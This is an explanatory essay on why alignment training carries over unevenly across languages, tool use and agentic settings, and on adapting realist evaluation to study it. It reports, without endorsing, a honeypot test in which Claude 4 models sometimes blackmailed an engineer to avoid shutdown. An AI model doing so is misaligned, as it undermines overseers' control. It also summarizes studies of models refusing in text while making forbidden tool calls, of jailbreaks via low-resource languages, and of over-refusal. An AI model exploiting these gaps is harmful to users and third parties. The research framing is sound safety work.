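# Why alignment training works in some deployment contexts and fails in others

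## How models are aligned and where they are then used

Alignment training is the stage of a language model's training in which developers try to make the model behave as they intend. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns language and facts, and it typically teaches the model to decline harmful requests, prefer good answers to poor ones and follow stated principles. People then use the same model under very different conditions, called deployment contexts. They write to it in dozens of languages, companies connect it to their databases and email accounts, and some users leave it to carry out long tasks unsupervised. A model that behaves well in one context may not behave well in another.

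Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then in matching versions with software tools it could use. The model refused 75% of the requests in chat, but with tools it took an unsafe action on the matching versions of 52% of those it had refused. The tool versions also named the tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Changing the language of a request can have a similar effect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests together with a web address and a tool for opening it. The model used the tool for 21% of the requests in English, 45% in Swahili and 77% in Igbo.

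The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the language problem in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as general but worst in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model settings and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. It is therefore too crude to say that models are safe in English and unsafe in other languages. Realist evaluation is an approach from social research for studying what works, for whom, in what circumstances, how and why. Researchers using it would explain what in a context lets trained behaviour carry over, or stops it, with testable statements called context-mechanism-outcome configurations. To write these statements, they would first need to know what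 the training consists of and what changes when the context does.

### Pretraining and alignment training

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that comes next. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists text from the public web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text such as a recipe for poison, and how well it handles a language depends heavily on how much of that language was in the data.

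Refusal training is the simplest of the three families of alignment training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model to make that refusal more probable. They usually add harmless requests with ordinary answers, including some that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Without these, the model may learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. The training data therefore consists of written requests and written replies. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) point out in *Before Retrieval Begins* that a model with tools first decides whether to call one, and this kind of training does not directly supervise that decision. In their tests of seven open-weight models, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal.

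Preference tuning uses comparisons in place of model answers. In its original form it runs as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better answer.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, r, that predicts these choices.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

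The third step usually models the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%.

Direct preference optimization uses the same pairs of answers but no reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference. They measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable each answer is under the model being trained than under the reference. They then adjust the model so that this gain is larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. This method takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning trains the model on new answers that it generates, though someone still has to choose the prompts.

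Both versions are limited by the comparisons they are trained on. A reward model will score any answer, including answers in situations that no rater ever judged, and the score doesn't show which answers those are. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, describes this problem in using a reward model to select good examples of a model acting under ethical pressure. Selection by a language model with written instructions worked better. The researchers attribute this to the reward model being poorly calibrated on what appropriate behaviour looks like in such a setting.

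Constitutional methods start from a written statement of principles or character. A model can judge which of two answers better fits a principle, taking the place of human raters. It can also rewrite draft answers to fit the statement, and the rewrites become training examples. Developers can also train directly on documents about the principles, much as in pretraining. Constitutional methods overlap with preference tuning, since the model's judgments can be used as preference data.

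A written principle might cover every case, which no list of examples can. For this reason, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses for its own models, generally favours judgement over strict rules, though it concedes that rules make behaviour easier to predict and check. It also warns that narrow rules can teach models unintended lessons. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does the person no good, might come to put covering itself above the needs of the people it talks to. The document presents this as current understanding, not as an experimental result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained with constitutional methods may learn to recite a principle without acting on it.

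### Generalization

All three families depend on generalization, which means that trained behaviour carries over to conditions that were not in the training data. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues observe that as the uses of AI broaden, it becomes harder to train a model for each scenario it will meet.

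Anthropic's Claude 4 models, from 2025, are a well-documented example of a gap in training coverage. Researchers tested them with honeypot evaluations, which are fictional scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes did. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was missing training, rather than training that rewarded such conduct by mistake. Nearly all of the harmlessness training had consisted of chat without tool calls, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat. They suggest that where training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on patterns from pretraining, including the many stories in which an AI behaves badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, though changing the name may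 also affect how a model treats a scenario in other ways.

Kutasov's group tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios that resemble the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell on the honeypots but not on a separate automated audit. Because a test score can improve without the model behaving better more broadly, evaluators want held-out evaluations, which test conditions that developers used neither in training nor in choosing the training method. A developer who tries ten methods and keeps the one with the best score on a test has fitted the method to that test, even if no item from it was in the training data.

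A broad set of tests gives more protection than a single one. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that had used equal amounts of computing power, one of which had received some training on traits such as truthfulness and caution. Across 53 evaluations that differed from the training data in task and format, the model trained on these traits did better on 44 and significantly worse on three, and an average alone would have concealed those three.

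### Deployment contexts

In every context, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces another. In ordinary chat, the input is the conversation so far, usually preceded by a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The output is prose for a person to read.

Translating a text replaces nearly all of its tokens but mostly preserves its meaning. Nawal and colleagues separately varied the language of the request, the web page that the model retrieved and the answer they required. They grouped the six languages other than English by the volume of public web text in each, with Chinese and Hindi as higher-resource languages and Swahili, Igbo, Haitian Creole and Lao as lower-resource ones. This volume is at best a rough guide to how much of each language the models were trained on, which their developers do not disclose.

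Tools also change the output. The input describes each available tool, including its name and the values it accepts, and the model may respond with a tool call, a structured command that makes software act. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the example of `query_clinical_data(dataset="patient_records")`, which fetches patient records from a database. The command contains no sentence that could express a refusal. It also takes effect immediately, whereas a harmful paragraph has no effect until someone acts on it.

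An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) similarly defines it as a system that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. The model receives the result of each call as new input and then chooses its next step. After an hour of work, most of the input may be web pages, emails and program output that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and the original request may be far back. Some of that material may contain instructions planted by a stranger. Harm can also build up over a series of steps, none of which looks alarming alone. Researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues apply it to a model with tools but no planning or memory, and they score the calls it proposes without carrying them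 out, so their results are evidence about tool use and only indirectly about long autonomous work.

In a team of agents, part of each model's input comes from other models. A coordinator might split a job among workers, giving each one its own piece and little information about the job's purpose. A worker's output then goes to another model, which may treat it as an instruction or as a fact. Training on conversations between one person and one assistant includes few examples of either situation.

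### Outcome measures

The most direct measure of failure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. Refusal is the share of requests that it declines. Low harmful compliance does not necessarily mean high refusal, because a model can also fail to help for reasons unrelated to safety. When Nawal and colleagues audited harmless responses from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% were genuine refusals. About half either cited trouble with the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Someone who counted only harmful answers would mistake this incompetence for caution, and a more fluent successor might be more dangerous.

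False refusal means declining a harmless request. Refusal rates must be reported with false refusal rates, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests. The two rates often rise together. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. False refusal rates also help to interpret differences in refusal between contexts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures refusal of harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model that follows instructions poorly in some language might refuse both kinds erratically. In low-resource languages, the models often answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which suggests a failure specific to safety.

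When models can use tools, evaluators count forbidden tool calls, which are calls that break a rule fixed in advance. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules as small programs, including one that detects a request for protected health data. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, so a very low rate may be mostly noise. Cartagena and Teixeira count an attempt even if other software blocks it, because they want to measure the model and not the safeguards around it. They also found that some models refused in writing but made the forbidden call in the same exchange, so evaluators need to check the calls even when the text is a refusal. A response can also be harmful when the model makes no call. In the tests for *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral-7B seldom opened the web page but frequently gave harmful answers based on its training.

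Measuring task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the model finishes correctly, guards against a different error, which is mistaking inactivity for safety. A model that rarely uses its tools will make few forbidden calls. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls among the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, partly because it used its tools so little. It called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

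Averaging can make even a sound measure misleading. In an invented example, two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and a failure is either harmful compliance in chat or a forbidden call with the email tool.

| Context | Requests | Failures, model A | Failures, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 800 | 8 (1%) | 48 (6%) |
| Swahili chat | 100 | 10 (10%) | 6 (6%) |
| English, with an email tool | 100 | 42 (42%) | 6 (6%) |
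| All | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |

Both models behave safely 94% of the time, so a buyer who saw only that average would have no reason to choose one over the other. Model A is much better for an English chat service, but it would fail far too often as an email assistant. The average also depends on the mix of requests, which the test's designer chooses. If each context gets equal weight, model A's failure rate rises to about 18%, while model B's stays at 6%.

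Published figures often combine several contexts into one average. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one from its chat product, averaged over seven languages. The average doesn't show whether the model does worse in Hindi, one of the seven, than in English, and none of the seven is a low-resource language. In the same document, Anthropic reports that the underlying model refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.71% when operating a computer. Those tests used different requests from the chat test and from each other, so the lower figures may be due to the tools, the requests or both.

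## How realist evaluation explains uneven results

Evaluators of social programmes faced uneven results long before anyone trained a language model. Gill and Turbin, who studied security cameras in two shops, recall that evaluations of crime prevention conflicted so badly that it became easy to conclude that nothing works. In *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), the sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley argued instead that if a programme succeeds in one town and fails in the next, there are reasons for the difference that evaluators can look for and test. In a later summary of the approach, *Realist Evaluation* (2004), they advise evaluators to stop asking simply whether a programme works.

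### How programmes bring about change

In a clinical trial, researchers treat one group and not another. If only the treated group improves, they conclude that the treatment was the cause. Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2005), in *Realist review*, call this the successionist view of causation. Realists hold a generative view, which requires researchers to also identify the process that connects the treatment to the result and the conditions in which that process operates. To judge whether a training course reduces unemployment, for instance, realists would ask whether it changed people's skills and motivation, and whether local employers had jobs to fill.

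Realists study how a programme works because its effects depend on how people respond. Fluoride in tap water works on anyone who drinks it, but a campaign for brushing twice a day works only on people who notice the advice, accept it and act on it. Pawson and Tilley think most social programmes resemble the campaign. A programme offers resources, such as information, money or the threat of punishment, and what people decide to do with them depends partly on their circumstances. When police in several cities made arrest mandatory in domestic violence cases, the results were mixed. Tilley suggests that arrest angered some people and shamed others, depending on their social conditions.

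For this reason, realists do not assign a programme a single effect size. An average over ten towns is true of those towns, but an eleventh town with different residents may get a different result.

In realist evaluation, a mechanism is the process through which people take up what a programme offers and change what they do, rather than the programme itself. A school breakfast club might improve attention in class because hungry children have eaten, because it keeps them out of trouble before lessons, or because parents and teachers get a chance to talk. Without proper supervision, it might also give children a place to plan misbehaviour. Several mechanisms can operate at once. Evaluators can rarely observe a mechanism directly and usually have to infer it from its effects.

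Context means the conditions that affect whether a mechanism operates. Pawson and Tilley warn against equating it with a place and regard age, sex and class as rough indicators at best. For a prison education course, the context may include whether a prisoner is free of drugs, has a home to return to and can find an employer willing to hire someone with a record. The outcome is usually a pattern of intended and unintended effects, which may differ between groups and change over time. Evaluators of a smoke alarm giveaway may learn more about how it works by counting the alarms people installed and maintained than by waiting for a change in fire deaths.

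Graham and McAleer (2018), in *An overview of realist evaluation for simulation-based education*, illustrate how context, mechanism and outcome are related with an example from Pawson and Tilley's book. A spark makes gunpowder explode because of the powder's chemical composition, which is the mechanism. Damp gunpowder does not explode, although it has the same ingredients. A failure in one context is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is missing, since the context may have kept it from operating.

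Pawson and Tilley show how to test for a mechanism using the example of a car park where crime falls after closed-circuit television (CCTV) is installed. At least three mechanisms could explain the fall, so the fall alone does not establish how the cameras reduced crime.

| Possible mechanism | What happens in the car park | How an evaluator can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The cameras record thefts, and police arrest the thieves | Count the arrests that came from the cameras and work out how much of the fall they explain |
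| Deterrence | Thieves fear the cameras and stay away | Check whether crime fell much further than those arrests can explain |
| Natural surveillance | More drivers use the car park, and their presence protects the cars | Compare crime when people are coming and going with crime when the car park is full but quiet |

Suppose thefts fell by 100 a year and the cameras led to two arrests. Detection would then probably explain little of the fall, and the owner might do better to buy more visible cameras than to hire staff to watch the screens.

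The effect of cameras can also wear off, because the programme's context changes as people learn how it works. Young people in town centres were wary of new cameras until they learned what the cameras covered and how quickly the police could respond. Some then staged fights in front of the cameras to waste police time.

A realist evaluation starts from a programme theory, a stated account of how and why the programme should work. Evaluators turn it into context-mechanism-outcome configurations, collect data to test them and revise the theory. They aim for middle-range theory, specific enough to test but general enough to apply to other programmes. For example, one scheme gave poorer smokers two weeks of free nicotine patches. An evaluator who treated the patches as an incentive could have used evidence from other programmes, which indicates that incentives work better when they are worth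 more and are easier to obtain. That evaluator would have known to check how much smokers would save by quitting. Many poor smokers buy cheap smuggled cigarettes, so they save less than the scheme's designers expected.

Realists look for patterns they call demi-regularities, which hold often enough to need an explanation, but not always. The *Realist evaluation briefing* from TASO, a British organisation that studies access to higher education, takes the term from the economist Tony Lawson. People's choices are neither random nor fully determined by their circumstances, so even a good theory will have exceptions.

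### Separating resources from reasoning

Pawson and Tilley summarized their scheme as context + mechanism = outcome. Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015), in *What’s in a mechanism?*, had trouble applying this formula, because they could not always tell which of their observations belonged to the context and which to the mechanism. They therefore divided the mechanism into the resources that a programme offers and the reasoning with which people respond:

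M(resources) + C → M(reasoning) = O

The formula describes a causal sequence, not arithmetic. A programme brings resources (M) into an existing context (C), the resources change how people there reason (also M), and their changed reasoning leads to the outcome (O).

Dalkin and colleagues developed the formula while evaluating a palliative care programme for people nearing the end of life at 14 general practices in one part of the United Kingdom. Staff were supposed to add patients in their last year of life to a register so that they could plan care around each patient's wishes. All 14 registered more patients with cancer than with other illnesses, and the gap was especially noticeable in care homes. The researchers were at first unsure whether the relevant context was the illnesses, the care homes or the register itself.

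With the new formula, the register became the resource and the unpredictable course of the illnesses became the context. Cancer usually brings a specific diagnosis and a steady decline, whereas older people with other conditions may worsen sharply and then improve considerably. This made professionals anxious about registering them, because they could not predict the decline, did not want to overfill the register and worried about patients who seemed fairly well but might deteriorate quickly. That anxiety is the reasoning, and fewer registrations are the outcome. Patients who decline suddenly without a plan may not die the way they wanted.

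The explanation is more useful than the finding alone that the register worked poorly for some patients, because it directs attention to the professionals' uncertainty. But Dalkin and colleagues offer it as an illustration and do not test it in the article against other explanations, such as that doctors failed to recognize that these patients were dying.

The case also led them to question the gunpowder example. Gunpowder either explodes or does not, but the professionals' anxiety varied in strength. It grew as patients' illnesses progressed and was weaker in staff with more experience of such patients. Dalkin and colleagues therefore compare a mechanism involving human judgement to a dimmer switch. An evaluator who expects an on/off switch may record only that a mechanism was present, and miss that it was strong in one practice and weak in another.

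The formula does not settle every dispute about labels. Graham and McAleer applied it to courses in which medical students practise on simulators. An earlier reporting guideline had listed the type of simulator as context, but under the formula the simulator is a resource and so part of the mechanism, while the students' level of expertise is the context.

Shaw, Steele Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention*, go further and argue that the distinction between context and mechanism may be arbitrary. They studied a team in Ontario that visited patients with complex needs at home. Patients and carers felt they could rely on the team, which separate organizations had set up together. In 2010 the province had passed a law on the quality of care, and its announcement gave the organizations' leaders a justification for cooperating. The announcement is therefore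 a mechanism if a researcher wants to explain why the organizations cooperated, but the law is part of the context if the researcher wants to explain the patients' experience. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the label depends on which link in the causal chain a researcher is studying, and that researchers should record and justify their choice. This makes configurations harder to compare between studies, but researchers can still test them by checking, for example, whether similar organizations cooperated less where no such law existed.

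Shaw and colleagues also ask what counts as reasoning. They give the example of an experienced driver, who may stop at a stop sign without conscious thought, and leave readers to decide whether this is reasoning.

Users of the method have not agreed on what counts as a mechanism. Astbury and Leeuw (2010) noted lingering confusion about the term. Lacouture, Breton and colleagues (2015), in *The concept of mechanism from a realist approach*, examined 49 documents on public health and found that no attribute of Pawson's definition appeared in all of them. A few treated a programme's activities as its mechanisms, a confusion the term was meant to prevent. Pawson's own wording had also changed. In 2002 a mechanism was people's interpretation of a programme, but by 2006 it could be a power of either people or social structures.

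Many evaluators do not carry out the full method. Salter and Kothari (2014), in *Using realist evaluation to open the black box of knowledge translation*, reviewed 14 studies of efforts to bring research findings into health care. Six were plans for studies not yet completed, and only four reported configurations that the researchers had refined in light of their results. The researchers who commented on the method found it slow and expensive.

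### Explanations written after the results

A more serious objection is that an ingenious evaluator can write a configuration to fit almost any result. Pawson and Tilley's summary contains a good example, a study by Duguid of a higher education course in Canadian prisons. Duguid compared the share of prisoners whom a statistical model expected to stay out of prison with the share who did. These figures are for men with serious convictions who came from broken homes and had dropped out of school:

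| Age on admission | Predicted to stay out | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 43% | 69% |
| 22–25 | 43% | 41% |
| 26–30 | 40% | 41% |
| 31–35 | 40% | 57% |
| 36 and over | 47% | 89% |

The proposed explanation is that the course sheltered the youngest men from the macho culture of the prison wings, while the oldest had matured or saw the course as a last chance. Men in their twenties may have been too proud of their criminal status to benefit. These explanations are plausible, but if the men in their twenties had gained most, someone could have explained that too, by saying that they were mature enough to study seriously and still had time to start again. Duguid also made dozens of such comparisons, and some large gaps will appear by chance, especially in small groups. Pawson and Tilley do not give the group sizes. They do call the explanations hypotheses in development, and Duguid went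 on to refine them with further comparisons and interviews.

Their account of a project in Charlotte, North Carolina, shows that the problem can arise even when evaluators name the mechanism in advance. Thieves were stealing appliances from newly built houses. Clarke and Goldstein, working with the police, reasoned that builders could remove the reward for burglary by waiting to install appliances until the buyers moved in. Thefts of the targeted appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses among the 12 builders who took part, and from 4.1 to 1.8 among the 47 who did not. Pawson and Tilley's interpretation is that the benefits spread because thieves came to expect less from any new house in the district. A sceptic would reply that builders who changed nothing did almost as well, so something else probably reduced the thefts. Thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts, which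 suggests a local cause but does not identify it.

Realists try to resolve such disputes by adjudication, which means working out what each rival explanation predicts and looking for evidence on which the predictions differ, as in the car park. In Charlotte, evaluators could have asked convicted burglars what they expected to find in new houses. A randomized trial might also have helped. Pawson and Tilley reject such experiments for social programmes, but Bonell and colleagues dispute that position. Pawson and Tilley admit that another explanation is always possible and that evaluators can rule out only as many as is practical. This is a fair answer when evaluators carry out the tests, but a configuration fitted to known results and never tested is still a guess.

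### Realist synthesis

If the same mechanism operates in different programmes, evidence about one programme can help to explain another. Realist synthesis, also called realist review, uses this idea to combine existing studies. *RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) traces the method to a 2002 article by Pawson. Pawson and others developed it in a 2004 working paper and in *Realist review*, and Pawson published a book on it in 2006.

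One of Pawson's 2002 syntheses compared five policies of naming and shaming, including hospital death rates published in the United States, newspaper lists of people who had not paid a local tax, and a British index of the cars easiest to steal. The car index seemed to work best. In 1992 it rated seven ranges of car as high risk, six of them made by Ford, and Ford quickly improved its security. Pawson proposed five conditions for this success: Ford had a reputation to protect, buyers could punish it in the market, they could easily choose another car, the press was very interested, and the government department behind the index had authority. The other policies met only one or two of these conditions. But five policies were too few to establish which conditions were necessary.

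Pawson and colleagues explain the method using the publication of hospital performance figures. The main steps are as follows, although reviewers often return to earlier ones:

1. State the programme theory. Reviewers gather accounts of how the policy should work from officials, practitioners and documents. Here, the figures identify poor hospitals, the public learns about them, patients or regulators put pressure on them, and they improve. Reviewers also list rival theories, for instance that hospitals will dispute the figures or manipulate them.
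2. Search in rounds. The first round gives an overview of the literature, and later ones look for theories and then for evidence to test them. A last round fills gaps when the synthesis is nearly complete. Following references from one paper to another is often productive. In one review, it supplied 52% of the empirical studies, compared with 35% from database searches.
3. Judge documents by relevance and rigour. A document is relevant if it bears on the theory under test, and rigorous if its methods support the particular inference that the reviewers want to draw. Reviewers do not reject a study for its design alone, because a weak study may contain one sound and useful finding.
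4. Extract information about contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. One study may describe how patients read the figures and another how hospitals responded, so reviewers take different information from each.
5. Look for contrary cases. If publication improved some hospitals but not others, the difference may reveal a condition that the theory left out.
6. Refine the theory. The result is conditional advice about where a policy is likely to work and what may go wrong, with no overall effect size.

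Review teams do not always follow this plan. *The “realist search”*, a survey of published practice, reports that many teams ran one large search for all purposes and searched for programme theory poorly or not at all. This weakens the later steps because reviewers who never looked for rival theories have little to test their own against.

Two careful teams of reviewers could read the same documents and arrive at different configurations. Pawson and colleagues concede that others cannot reproduce a realist synthesis as they can a review that follows the rules of Cochrane, an organization known for its reviews of medical evidence. They respond that reviewers should make their reasoning explicit, so that readers can follow it from each study to the conclusion. This helps readers spot bad inferences, but it doesn't measure how often independent teams would agree.

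### The RAMESES standards

Wong and colleagues developed standards for reporting realist syntheses as part of a project called RAMESES. They had examined about 35 published syntheses, and the most common fault was a failure to engage properly with the realist idea of explanation. To agree on the standards, they used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts comments on successive drafts. The panel had 37 members from 27 organizations in six countries. In the first round, 22 members suggested items to include. In the next two rounds, members rated each item for relevance and clarity, with response rates of 93% and 89%. By March 2012 they had agreed on the content and wording of 19 items.

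Some items would suit any review, such as a clear title, an informative abstract and a statement of who paid for the work. Others reflect the realist method. Reviewers should explain why they chose it, report any changes to their original plan and describe each round of searching. They should justify what they included and excluded, state what information they extracted and show how they analysed it. The main findings should focus on building and testing theory.

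The notes to the items address the disputes about labels and judgement. Wong and colleagues ask reviewers to specify what they classed as context, mechanism and outcome, to show how they reached their main inferences and, where appropriate, to discuss findings that seemed to contradict the theory. The standards cover only reporting, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether syntheses that follow them reach more accurate conclusions. Pawson was one of the paper's five authors, so the standards are best read as what experienced users of the method think a reader needs in order to check their work.

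## Whether the scheme can be applied to trained models

Pawson and Tilley developed realist evaluation for programmes that people can take up or ignore. To apply it to a language model, researchers must first decide what corresponds to the programme, the participant and the context. The choice depends on whether they want to explain how training changed the model or how the trained model behaves in use.

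### Two ways to apply the scheme

These are the training mapping and the deployment mapping in the table below. Both rely on the idea of a disposition, which is a tendency to behave a certain way under the right conditions. Dry gunpowder, for example, tends to explode when a spark reaches it.

| | Training mapping | Deployment mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained model about to undergo alignment training | A trained model that receives a request |
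| Context | What pretraining left in the model, such as its command of Swahili | Language, tools, system prompt and other conditions of use |
| Mechanism | The process by which training changes the model | A learned disposition, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests |
| Outcome | A disposition, which may be broad or narrow | What the model does with the request |
| How to test it | Give different pretrained models the same training | Give one trained model the same request under different conditions |

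In the training mapping, alignment training is the programme, the pretrained model is the participant, and pretraining is the context. Pretraining can count as context even though it produced the participant. Shaw and colleagues report that Pawson's later work includes individuals' characteristics and capacities in context, and a model's capacities come largely from pretraining.

This mapping can explain why the same training works better on one model than on another. Suppose developers use the same English examples to teach two models to refuse, but only one model saw much Swahili in pretraining. If that model processes English and Swahili requests with the same meaning in similar ways, its refusals may carry over to Swahili, while the other model's may not. The mapping also fits the suggestion by Kutasov's group that models fall back on patterns from pretraining where alignment training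 gives too little guidance.

It is less useful for a single model that refuses a request in chat and then makes a forbidden tool call, because both results come from the same pretraining and training. The deployment mapping deals with this case. In that mapping, training has already produced a disposition, which the conditions of use may or may not activate. *Using qualitative research to explore intervention mechanisms*, a study of an anti-bullying programme, adds that context can affect both whether a mechanism starts and whether it is strong enough once it has started. A request in Igbo might fail to activate a model's disposition to refuse, while a system prompt that requires the model to finish every task might overpower it.

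The two mappings describe successive links in one causal chain. The disposition is the outcome of the first link and the mechanism in the second, which is the kind of relabelling that Shaw and colleagues found in their study of home visits. Unless researchers state which link they are studying, a phrase such as "the context was Swahili" could mean that the pretraining data contained little Swahili or that the user wrote in Swahili. Explaining a harmful answer by "weak safety in Swahili" would likewise leave open whether the model lacks the disposition or has one that Swahili does not activate. In the second case, translating requests into English before the model reads them might be enough. If the model never acquired the disposition in any language, translation won't help.

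Another option is to treat the people who use a model as the participants. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) takes a similar approach with what it calls linking mechanisms, which connect a system's behaviour to its effects through the people who use it. For example, a busy recruiter might simply accept the candidates that a system ranks highest. Realist evaluation suits such cases without adjustment because people do the reasoning, but it then explains only what happens after the model produces its output, not why the model produced it.

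### Mechanisms without choices

The most obvious objection to both mappings is that models do not make choices in the sense that realist evaluation requires. Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) argue in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* that a mechanism depends on how participants respond to the resources a programme offers, and that participants decide whether to change. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters without the model making any such decision. In Pawson and Tilley's comparison between putting fluoride in tap water and campaigning for people to brush their teeth, alignment training looks more like the fluoride.

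Other evaluators define mechanisms more widely. Astbury and Leeuw (2010), in *Unpacking Black Boxes*, describe them as underlying entities, processes or structures that operate in particular contexts to generate outcomes. They say mechanisms are usually hidden and sensitive to context, and none of these features requires a decision. Their example is a clock, which nobody can understand by watching its hands. Critics' objection to such imagery, that people aren't machines, doesn't apply to explanations of neural networks.

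The wide definition is in current use. *Protocol for a realist evaluation of a COPD clinical pathway in Saskatchewan*, a plan for studying the care of people with a chronic lung disease, adopts it alongside the narrower idea of resources and reasoning. Lacouture and colleagues, however, define a mechanism as an element of the reasoning and reactions of individuals or groups. Applying the scheme to models therefore means setting aside part of what many realists mean by "mechanism". The remaining claim, that a hidden process produces different results in different contexts, makes sense for models.

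Giving up reasoning has a practical drawback. Evaluators can ask people why they acted as they did, but asking a model is less promising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that a model's pretraining data cannot include records of its own behaviour, since the model did not yet exist, and that later training does little to reward it for predicting itself. They acknowledge experiments in which models could describe habits that researchers had trained into them. But it is much harder for a model to predict what it would do with unfamiliar tools in a situation that a questionnaire describes only briefly. Researchers who study models therefore rely more on experiments and on measurements of internal activity.

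### Explanations that AI researchers already use

One possible objection is that the scheme adds nothing to existing concepts. AI researchers already use "distribution shift" for a difference between training conditions and deployment conditions. Statisticians already have moderators, which change the size of an effect, and mediators, which carry an effect from cause to outcome. *A typology of useful evidence* presents realist evaluation and mediated-moderation analysis, which combines moderators and mediators, as alternative ways to test what works for whom.

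Researchers can apply the scheme to trained models only if they name a mechanism and measure it separately from the outcome. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English chat, but only 60% in Swahili chat and 60% in English when it has tools. A moderator analysis would show the same drop of 35 percentage points in both cases, and "distribution shift" would describe both equally well. Now suppose researchers can also tell from the model's internal activity whether it has detected harm. If it usually misses the harm in Swahili but detects it when it has tools, the two drops have different causes. Developers would need to improve detection in Swahili, but with tools they would need to improve the step from detection to refusal.

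Naming a mechanism also makes the explanation easier to refute. If detection is as good in Swahili as in English, poor detection cannot explain the extra failures. But if the only evidence that a disposition was inactive is that the model failed to refuse, the objection is correct, because the explanation merely repeats the result.

Some explanations from AI research already name mechanisms. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, in which abilities from pretraining extend to conditions that safety training did not cover. For instance, a model might understand Swahili well enough to answer a harmful question but have learned to refuse mainly in English.

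If competing objectives cause a failure, weakening the instruction to be helpful should restore refusals without any new training. If mismatched generalization causes it, training on examples from the neglected context should help more. Evidence that distinguishes the two explanations can be hard to obtain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looks for mismatched generalization by combining manipulations that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that the combination lies outside what safety training covered. But a combination might also put more pressure on the model to comply, so competing objectives could explain a failure too.

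Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a model's scaffold from the situations it encounters in the world. The scaffold is the software around the model that gathers its inputs, provides tools and memory, and turns its outputs into actions. Developers who rely on alignment training assume that good behaviour will carry over both to new scaffolds and to new situations. Moving a model from chat to an email agent tests the first assumption, and giving that agent an unfamiliar kind of dispute to settle tests the second.

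Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider the assumption about scaffolds to be the more neglected. A scaffold changes what the model receives, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information. Training a model inside one scaffold may not solve the problem, because companies that buy access to the model will build their own. New situations are also difficult, because nobody can assume that a system with such complex behaviour will act in them as it did in tests. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive only because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence on scaffolds as preliminary, and how far behaviour carries over remains an empirical question.

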